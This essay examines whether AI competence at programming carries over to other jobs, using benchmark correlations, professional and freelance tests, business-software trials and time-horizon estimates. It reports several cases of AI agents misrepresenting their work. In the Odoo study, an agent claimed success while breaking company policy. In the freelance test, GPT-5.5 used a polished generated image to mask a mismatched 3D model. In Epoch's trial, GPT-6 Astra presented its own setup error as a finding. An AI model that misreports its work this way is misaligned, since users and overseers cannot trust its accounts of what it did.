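Most of these experiments used small models and short questions. The agents that now do software work are much larger and may take hundreds of steps, so habits such as checking their work matter more. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) studied such habits by giving Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, further reinforcement learning on 1,700 software tasks. On most tasks, the model earned credit for each hidden test it passed, but no credit at all if it broke a working feature.

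The model improved on all six outside benchmarks the researchers tried. On DeepSWE, which involves adding new features to existing programs, its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent. The model also completed five of 20 very large projects, up from one.

Before the training, the model usually built most of what it was asked for but missed a detail. The median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. On a task with 20 requirements, the model met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong part of the program. After training, it put them in the right place. Another task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no working example to compare against. The trained model first wrote a program that compresses files, so it could check whether its unpacker recovered the originals.

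Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. Accountants and lawyers also need to meet every requirement, protect what already works and find an independent way to check their work. But all six benchmarks tested programming and other command-line work. Most of the researchers' examples of better habits also came from tasks that the model newly solved, where one would expect to find better habits. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks.

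Another Surge AI study found transfer between occupations, but from office work to programming rather than the reverse. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of fixing and extending programs, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

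Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the gain came from practice with a difficulty common to long tasks, which is keeping track of what matters while working on details. An agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions might convert every contract to a monthly price for easier comparison and overlook that one renews next week. A programming agent can similarly get absorbed in a small repair and forget what the user wanted. After the office training, the model reread less and wrote shorter changes, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers call the link to long tasks a hypothesis because they didn't compare this training with an equal amount of training on short tasks.

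The argument that automating software development implies general AI depends on skills carrying over from programming to other work, which neither Surge AI study tested. If habits carry over from office work to programming, they may or may not carry over the other way. When Hu and colleagues trained small models on knowledge questions, the models got better at mathematics, but training on mathematics made them worse at knowledge questions.

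Skills transfer unevenly even within software. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on artificial exercises such as finding the function responsible for a given behaviour. The agents gained 25.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, but only 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests and 5.1 on one for building whole code libraries. Given how much the gains varied between programming tasks, one shouldn't expect the same training to help much with work outside software, such as employment law.

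Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, show how programming habits can mislead an agent in other work. They built a fictional company in Odoo, a program that many businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff, and had a coding agent run parts of it. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80 percent on easy tasks such as creating an invoice, but its performance broke down as tasks involved more decisions and constraints.

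In one task, company policy was to buy only from American suppliers. The agent wrote code that accepted suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, instead of looking up each supplier's country in the database. The code ran, and the agent continued with the task.

The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the computer rejected faulty code immediately but gave no warning when the agent broke company policy. Coding practice may have taught the agent that work is finished once the code runs. The study covered only 20 scenarios and used models from 2025. Mehta and colleagues rewarded their agent for meeting every requirement, even when it couldn't see the tests, and similar training might correct the fault.

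### A general factor in benchmark scores

Outsiders cannot retrain a leading company's model without code to see how its other abilities change, but they can compare models' published scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank them in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. So a test from another field predicted a model's rank nearly as well as a test from the same field.

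Researchers summarise many such correlations with principal component analysis. A chart of two tests could show each model as a dot, with its coding score on the horizontal axis and its science score on the vertical. If the dots lie close to a diagonal line, one number, the model's position along the line, is enough to estimate both scores. The analysis finds this line, called the first principal component, and calculates how much of the variation between models it captures. The same method works with dozens of tests. The second component is the line at right angles to the first that captures the most of the remaining variation.

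If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 4.2/5, or 84 percent. With five unrelated tests it would still be 20 percent, and with 20 unrelated tests it would be 5 percent. A given share therefore means more when it comes from more tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the benchmarks behind its index of AI capability. The first component, which Epoch AI interprets as general capability, captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in this component, and the weights were fairly similar, with 0.30 for a graduate science test and 0.29 for a coding test.

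The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but weak at vision and very advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had not become equally strong at everything else.

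*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar general factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The study treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Most benchmarks consist of written tasks graded with an answer key or an automatic test. A factor common to all of them might reflect skill at such tasks and might not extend to work such as calming an angry client.

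### What a high correlation predicts

Suppose coding and another ability, such as legal reasoning, correlate at 0.8 across models, and the scores follow normal distributions. A model whose coding score is 2 standard deviations above average is in the top 2 or 3 percent. The best estimate of its legal score is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average. Actual legal scores vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. For its legal score to also be 2 standard deviations above average, the model has to exceed the estimate by 0.4, which is two thirds of 0.6, and the chance of that is about 25 percent.

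| Correlation with coding | Expected score in the other ability | Chance of reaching 2 | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 25% | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 20% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 50% |

An outstanding coding model is thus almost certain to be better than average at law, but probably less outstanding there. A model chosen for its coding may owe part of its skill to strengths that apply only to coding.

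The chance that an AI that excels at coding also excels at other things falls quickly as the number of things grows. If ten other abilities all correlate at 0.8 with coding and with each other, a model 2 standard deviations above average in coding has about a 1 percent chance of reaching that level in all ten. This matters for the claim that AI could do most human jobs, although an AI may not need to be equally exceptional in every field to be good enough.

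The calculation compares models only with other models. A model could be 1.6 standard deviations above the average model at legal reasoning and still be much worse than a lawyer if all the models were poor at it, and a below-average model could still be better than a lawyer. Finding out what a model can do in a job requires testing it against the standard of that job.

### Why correlation can overstate transfer

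Skill at programming and skill at law would correlate strongly across AI models released over several years, even if practice at one never helped with the other. Newer models are usually larger or trained on more data of every kind, so they tend to beat older ones at both. Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words because they tend to be older.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the general factor in AI models' test scores is explained by release date. He compared 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. The general factor, taken as the first component, captured 90 percent of the variation in scores. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each test.

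He then adjusted for release date by subtracting from each model's score the score expected of a model released at that time. The average correlation between the tests was still 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variation, the same share that the formula above gives for five tests that correlate at 0.71. So the adjustment weakens the general factor, but most of it remains.

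Transfer doesn't fully explain what remains either. At any one time, companies offer both large models and small, cheap ones, and the large models are usually better at both programming and science. Some companies also have more computing power or better data than others. Petty and colleagues warn that comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of code, because the models differ in many other ways and companies often don't publish the details.

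Automating about 90 percent of software development can be evidence of general AI even if skill at programming doesn't carry over to other abilities, because skills that companies train together tend to appear together. But this evidence is only as reliable as that pattern, which could stop holding if companies changed what they train.

### What happens when companies concentrate on one field

Heavy training in one field can weaken the correlation between abilities. Suppose companies give their models different amounts of training that improves only coding, enough to double the variance of coding scores while leaving legal scores unchanged. A correlation of 0.8 between the two scores would fall to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. A model 2 standard deviations above average in coding would then be expected to score 1.1 standard deviations above average in law, instead of 1.6. Anyone still using the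 old correlation would overestimate the legal ability of the models with the most coding training.

This is a serious problem for the argument from software, because an AI that does 90 percent of software development will almost certainly have been trained heavily on coding tasks. Correlations among earlier models are least reliable for models trained this way.

Krakauer found a hint that such a change has begun. He divided the models by release date and repeated his analysis on four tests. The first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven released over the following six months, and only 64 percent among the four most recent. He links the drop to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which improved more at hard mathematics and science than at recalling facts.

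The last figure is weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, even random scores would give a first component that explains about 60 percent of the variance. Some of the tests had also become too easy. When every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely chance, and chance differences don't correlate across tests. The fall from 92 to 80 percent is based on 15 models, which is still a small sample.

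Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

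Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. The experiments on training suggest something in between. Learning to reason step by step seems to help with almost everything, as one would expect in a deep world, while later practice at code seems to help mostly with similar tasks.

In a deep world, an AI that has mastered software should need little extra training to do well at insurance claims or tax advice, while in a contingent world it would be good at them only if its developer had also trained it on that work. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether general capability predicts models' scores on a benchmark unlike anything in their training. But outsiders don't know what the companies have trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks would qualify.

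## How AI that programs well performs in other occupations

Benchmark correlations can't show whether one underlying ability makes the leading models good at programming, but researchers can test the same models on other jobs. Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025. Two months later, Shumer wrote that gains in coding reach other fields, sometimes after about a year. If skill at programming is good evidence of general ability, then by December 2026 AI should be doing most other computer work nearly as well, or at least be catching up quickly.

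Nobody has shown that AI can do 90 percent of developers' work, measured in hours. So even if today's AI fails at accountancy, an AI that could do that much of developers' work might still succeed at it. A wide gap between AI's performance in software and in other occupations would count against the claim that automating software implies general AI mainly if the gap stayed wide as models improved.

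### Professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional tasks in 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP. From each they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the spreadsheet, slide deck or other product that the professional delivered. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

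To score a model, an expert in the same occupation compares its work with the professional's without being told which is which. The graders could sometimes guess the source because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the published results, three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at 220 of the tasks.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, where experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent. For example, it would score 55 percent if a tenth of comparisons ended in ties.

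Later models did better. Kahn reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025, matched the experts across a wide range of tasks and beat them in many fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, still runs the GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

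The experts often disagreed. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with a human 66 percent of the time. Kahn concludes that the headline scores could have a wide margin of error. A simple model shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose that one of the two products really is better, and that each expert recognises it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

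*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This equals 0.71 when *p* is about 0.82, so each expert would be wrong in about 18 percent of comparisons. These errors pull every score towards 50 percent. A model whose work was worse on every task would still win 18 percent of the time, and one that was better on 20 percent of tasks would score about 31 percent. The effect is small when the model and the experts are about equally good, because errors for and against the model almost cancel out. Disagreement among graders is therefore a weak reason to doubt that models had caught up with the experts on these tasks.

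It is a better reason to doubt that a company could use such a grader to check AI's work piece by piece. Kahn also notes that few companies could accept a wrong verdict on a third of what they send out.

The models' mistakes resembled those of coding agents. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions, though GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by converting files to images and inspecting them. It did so in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Part of the gap with human work therefore came from a failure to check, a problem that Mehta and colleagues also found and reduced in programming.

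GDPval leaves out work that would be harder for AI. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. The tasks also exclude work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, specialised company software or conversations with other people.

### Paid freelance projects

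A month after GDPval appeared, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower figure from a different test. The test uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the brief and files the client supplied, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours and $633.

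One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring, but with a differently cut stone. Another needed a one-minute animation for a tree-care company, timed to a voiceover. Other projects involved architecture, audio production, data analysis and web apps.

The test's main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, and so acceptable to a reasonable client. The best agent's rate was 2.5 percent at first. By July 2026 the highest rate was Claude Fable 5's 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

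This sixfold rise came partly from better models and partly from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, ran the newer models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which has higher prices.

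Udari Sehwag, who helped create the index, said in HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that the main problem was reliability, because agents completed parts of projects but usually failed to finish them. AI did better at logos and similar images, and evaluators sometimes preferred its work to a person's.

AI's work can also look finished when it isn't. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. An evaluator would notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its evaluators with an AI judge tuned to give older models the right average score. The judge rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, almost three times the figure from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company that used such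 a judge for reinforcement learning would reward some work that clients would reject. Researchers found the same problem when they trained models on written criteria.

The index leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also leaves out back-end development, which is writing the code that runs behind a website, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a browser. Including back-end work would probably raise the automation rate, and including work that involves talking to clients would probably lower it.

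### Why the two tests disagree

In late 2025, AI matched experts on GDPval but failed at almost everything on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests count work as good as the professional's as a success, so their rules for success do not explain the difference. Evaluators agreed over 94 percent of the time on the Remote Labor Index and 71 percent of the time on GDPval, but this does not clearly make the Remote Labor Index more trustworthy, because agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time.

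The freelance projects are longer, but their length does not seem to explain the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate was flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, even though a long project offers more chances to make a mistake and time is a good guide to difficulty in programming. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

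The kind of work is a more likely cause. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Much of the freelance work requires judging by eye or ear whether something is right, and operating graphical programs. An agent can write a script that models a ring, but it must then notice if the prongs holding the stone look amateurish. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute part of the disagreement to each team having created its own tasks.

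The premise that other jobs require little beyond what software work requires is at least plausible for an accountant or a lawyer. It is false for an animator or a product designer, even though they work entirely at a computer. An AI could do nearly all software development without being able to judge whether an animation moves naturally.

Neither test measures the share of jobs that AI could do. Brand and Burnham reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could fully take over a digital profession.

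### Running a company's software

Business software tests more directly whether programming skill helps with other work, because a coding agent can operate it by writing code. In the study by Ivanov and colleagues, agents wrote code to run a fictional company in Odoo, a business program. They had login details for the database and a few basic examples, but no full documentation. A program then compared the final database with the correct one to check whether the agents had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records properly and followed company policy.

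In one scenario, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days and has $12,000 to spend, and another needs 30 within ten days and has $9,000. Both can pay up to $300 a chair. Company policy requires a gross margin of at least 25 percent, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. The agent must decide how to divide the chairs in stock, how many more to make, and which suppliers can deliver the parts cheaply enough and in time. Then it has to enter the orders.

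Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the easy scenarios but got worse as Ivanov and colleagues added constraints. It first found workable but needlessly expensive solutions, then stopped meeting the constraints at all. This doesn't show that it was worse than a human manager, because with five or more decisions and as many constraints, people also found many of the problems hard to solve without a computer.

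Other failures involved no difficult calculation. In one scenario, the agent picked out American suppliers by words in their names, a shortcut that would have accepted a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and rejected an Ohio firm called Smith & Sons. In another, the agent had to dispose of circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, found no fridge in the database and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, when they were in the warehouse with everything else.

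The agent still reported success in nearly every case, because Odoo flagged faulty code but not broken policies. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code added to this overconfidence, but they did not test an agent without that training. Odoo would not warn a human clerk either, but a clerk would probably know that a firm's name is a bad guide to its country.

The comparison with GPT-5 supports the argument from software. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in the code that carried them out. GPT-5 would therefore have managed this company better if it had programmed better, even with the same business judgement.

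Newer models have overtaken both. The closest current equivalent is AutomationBench, a set of 657 tasks from Zapier, whose product connects business applications. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program checks the final state of the software against fixed criteria, with no AI judge. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 41.4 percent. The best score on Zapier's leaderboard is now 56.3 percent, at $1.69 per task.

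Some of the failures may have little to do with ability. Fable 5.1's safety filter blocked steps in many tasks, and another model, Claude Opus 5, had to help with about 40 percent of them.

The leading models still fail at more than four in ten of these office procedures, but they are improving fast. Because a program can check the results, companies can train models on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. The improvement could therefore come from general ability or from this practice, and the scores alone don't show which.

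### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The tasks came from its own work and ranged from designing graphics to planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

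Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision, and that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so meeting 65 percent of the criteria does not mean doing 65 percent of the work. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

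The models did better at coding, data analysis and other clearly defined tasks than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from. This is what one would expect if training on tasks with checkable results had not fully carried over to other work. But the gap is narrowing on some tasks. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

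Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models in November. None of the six met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a small research organisation, and its tasks provide little evidence about performance in insurance or logistics. They are useful because the people who set and graded them do the same work every day and would notice mistakes an outside grader might miss.

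### The same model on different tests

A single model's scores can vary widely between tests of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that the same model fully completed only 18.5 percent of tasks on a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, and scored 35.8 percent on a test of business operations.

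Mercor's score alone could make AI look close to doing a lawyer's work, while the score from Harvey's test alone could make it look nowhere near. Part of the difference probably comes from how the tests are scored. If a contract review has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one, it meets 95 percent of them on average but meets all 20 only about 36 percent of the time.

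Noeri also gave a smaller open model extra training in each field. After this training, the model fully completed 40.5 percent of the legal tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 5.5, one of the strongest general models. Noeri sells this kind of training and published the comparison itself. If the result holds up, training in the field gave the smaller model something the general model lacked. That would be expected in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability needs its own training.

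In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) use the same scale to score AI models in 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including software engineering, finance, law, biology and chip design. The best model scored only 12 percent when they published the test in early November 2026. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall despite being "bad at software engineering" (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Among the top models, then, the one that programs best need not be the best at everything else, as the calculation about correlated abilities also suggested.

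AI has improved broadly on more ordinary tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 assessments in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks. They tested whether AI suddenly becomes good at a few tasks at a time (a crashing wave) or improves gradually at most of them (a rising tide), and found mostly gradual improvement. This supports Shumer's view that AI improves at everything together, but only for the tasks studied, which all involve text and are ones a language model could plausibly help with. They exclude ring design and most other work in which AI is furthest behind.

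### Which occupations use AI most

Usage is weaker evidence of what AI can do, since people may use it for small parts of a job or correct everything it produces. But if AI were useful only to programmers, other workers would presumably have stopped using it.

Somerstep and colleagues studied a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model judged that about 790,000 of them, or 47 percent of the distinct English ones, concerned work. The researchers matched these to the tasks listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The arts, business and finance, and computing and mathematics each accounted for a larger share of use than of American employment. Among office professions, legal services used AI least, as Anthropic had also found in its own data. The most heavily represented field was computing in Anthropic's data but the arts in the public conversations.

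In the public collection of chats, AI use was spread across many occupations, but only 0.4 percent of occupations used it for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in Anthropic's data. Both figures depend on how many conversations a task needs before it counts. The public chats also come from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access, which lawyers with confidential documents would be unlikely to do. Many of the chats were with models as old as GPT-3.5.

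Technical departments still led in more recent research, which OpenAI published in December 2026. Weekly requests to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, according to Newsroom America's report on the research.

The same study by Somerstep and colleagues tested an agent in nine of the occupations that used AI often. The agent ran on Kimi K2.5, the general model underlying Cursor's Composer 2. It usually followed the right overall procedure, scoring 4.1 out of 5 on average, but made only about 60 percent of the required software calls correctly. At that rate, it would complete a task requiring five independent calls without an error only 8 percent of the time. These are rough estimates because Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the software and the user, and stronger models have since appeared.

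### How far other fields are behind coding

Shumer's lag of about a year is measured in time, but most tests report percentages. METR's time horizon measure makes it possible to convert test results into a lag. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for science questions and competition mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen were up to about 100 times shorter.

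If horizons in two fields double equally fast, the lag between them follows from the ratio of their lengths. Suppose the horizon doubles every *d* months and is *r* times shorter in the field that is behind. That field will need log₂(*r*) doublings to reach the level that software has now, so its lag is

*d* × log₂(*r*)

METR found that software horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

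| How many times shorter the horizon is | Lag if it doubles every 7 months | Lag if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months |

A one-year lag therefore corresponds to a time horizon three to eight times shorter than that of software. In METR's 2025 data, the lag behind software was close to zero for mathematics and science questions but two to four years for using a computer through its screen, a range that Shumer's single figure does not show.

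METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. If the doubling times are equal, the lag between fields stays the same number of months however good the models become. The measurements are too imprecise to detect a small difference in doubling times. METR (2026) put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At one doubling every seven months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about two years.

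The time-horizon method also doesn't suit every kind of work, because it assumes tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index don't fit that assumption. A model that can do some 40-hour animations but not a ten-minute music transcription has no meaningful time horizon for freelance work as a whole.

Comparing two generations of models on many tests can also show whether the gap is shrinking. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

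| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| Adding features to programs (DeepSWE) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| Changes a maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 1.1) | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| Moving databases (internal test) | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 |
| **Other work** | | | |
| Business software (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
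| Tasks from many occupations (Agents' Last Exam) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| Data science (internal test) | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| Design (internal test) | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| Computer-aided engineering design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% | 12.6 |

The average gain was 12 points in software and 11 in other work, so other fields improved about as much but remained behind. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Still, one would expect a larger difference between the gains if companies were improving only programming.

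Individual weaknesses can also shrink quickly. On a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. AI has also become much better at using a computer through its screen, the field where it was furthest behind in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill and gives credit for partly finished tasks. METR's estimate of a lag of several years may therefore be out of date.

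Shumer's figure of a year looks too long for professional documents. Models matched experts on GDPval at about the time coding agents began to work, although the tasks gave them all the context they needed. A year looks about right for multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. The best score on APEX-Agents in autumn 2026 was 75.5 percent, close to the 78 percent that the best model scored on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because nobody has checked that the two tests are equally hard relative to the jobs they represent.

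For design, animation and other freelance work, a year is too short. A model that completes 16 percent of projects is much further from replacing a freelancer than coding agents were from replacing a programmer in December 2025. But the ratio of successes to failures grew about sevenfold in roughly eight months. If it kept growing at that speed, the completion rate would pass 50 percent in early 2027 and 90 percent towards the end of that year. This forecast is based on two results from different set-ups, and part of the growth came from larger budgets and the added critic, a boost that can't be repeated.

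## From tasks to whole jobs

Even an AI that matched people at every kind of computer work might be unable to do most human jobs, because many jobs are physical and doing a job may take more than being able to do its tasks. But the fourth premise of the argument from software is that other jobs require little that software work does not, and the fifth is that anything able to do a job's tasks can do the job.

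### How many jobs need only a computer

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs tend to pay well and account for 46 percent of all wages. Dingel and Neiman were not writing about AI, but a job that someone can do entirely from home rarely involves lifting, driving or touching anyone. Their estimate is therefore a fair guide to how much work an AI without a body could reach. They regard 37 percent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

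If an AI could do all of these jobs but no others, it could do fewer than half of American jobs. To reach half, it would also have to do about a fifth of the jobs that must be done in person. Measured by share of total pay instead of number of jobs, it would be much closer to half.

| What one counts | Share that people could do from home | Share of the remaining work AI would need to reach half |
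|---|---|---|
| US jobs | 37% | 21% |
| US wages | 46% | 7% |
| The economy, by Karpathy's highest guess | 20% | 38% |

Karpathy's 10 to 20 percent was only a guess, and it is a share of the economy, while the 46 percent is a share of wages. If wages made up 60 percent of national income, 46 percent of wages would be about 28 percent of the economy, which is closer to Karpathy's figure.

Whether an AI counts as general can depend on whether jobs are weighted by wages or counted by headcount. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, and an AI that did only computer jobs would come close to that standard if wages measured value. It would fall well short of doing most jobs by headcount, and further short in poorer countries, where Dingel and Neiman found that people could do a smaller share of jobs from home.

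### Moravec's paradox

A machine that can do a difficult job can't necessarily do a simple one. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that skills people find easy are often harder to automate than skills they find difficult, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Engineers could get a computer to play draughts as well as an adult, but could not give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

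Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that they do it without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

Karpathy told Patel something similar about newborn zebras, which can run after their mothers within minutes. They have no time to learn this, so evolution must have built in most of the ability. Karpathy said AI companies train their models to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of repeating that process. That works well for programming, but a plumber's feel for when a pipe thread is about to strip isn't recorded on any web page.

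Factories have used robots for decades. In car plants, for example, robots have taken over spot-welding and spray-painting (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). A car plant suits robots because the same part arrives in the same position every time. A general-purpose robot would have to fix a sink in a cluttered, unfamiliar kitchen. By late 2026 no such robot had come close to doing a plumber's or a nurse's whole job.

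Driverless taxis have progressed further than most machines that work outside factories, but they do one job, and the last part of automating it was slow. Patel recalled in 2025 that Waymo's first cars had a person in the front seat in case something went wrong, and said people were still monitoring the cars. A driverless car also can't do some of a taxi driver's other tasks, such as carrying a passenger's suitcase to the door.

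The fourth premise is therefore false for most jobs if one counts by headcount.

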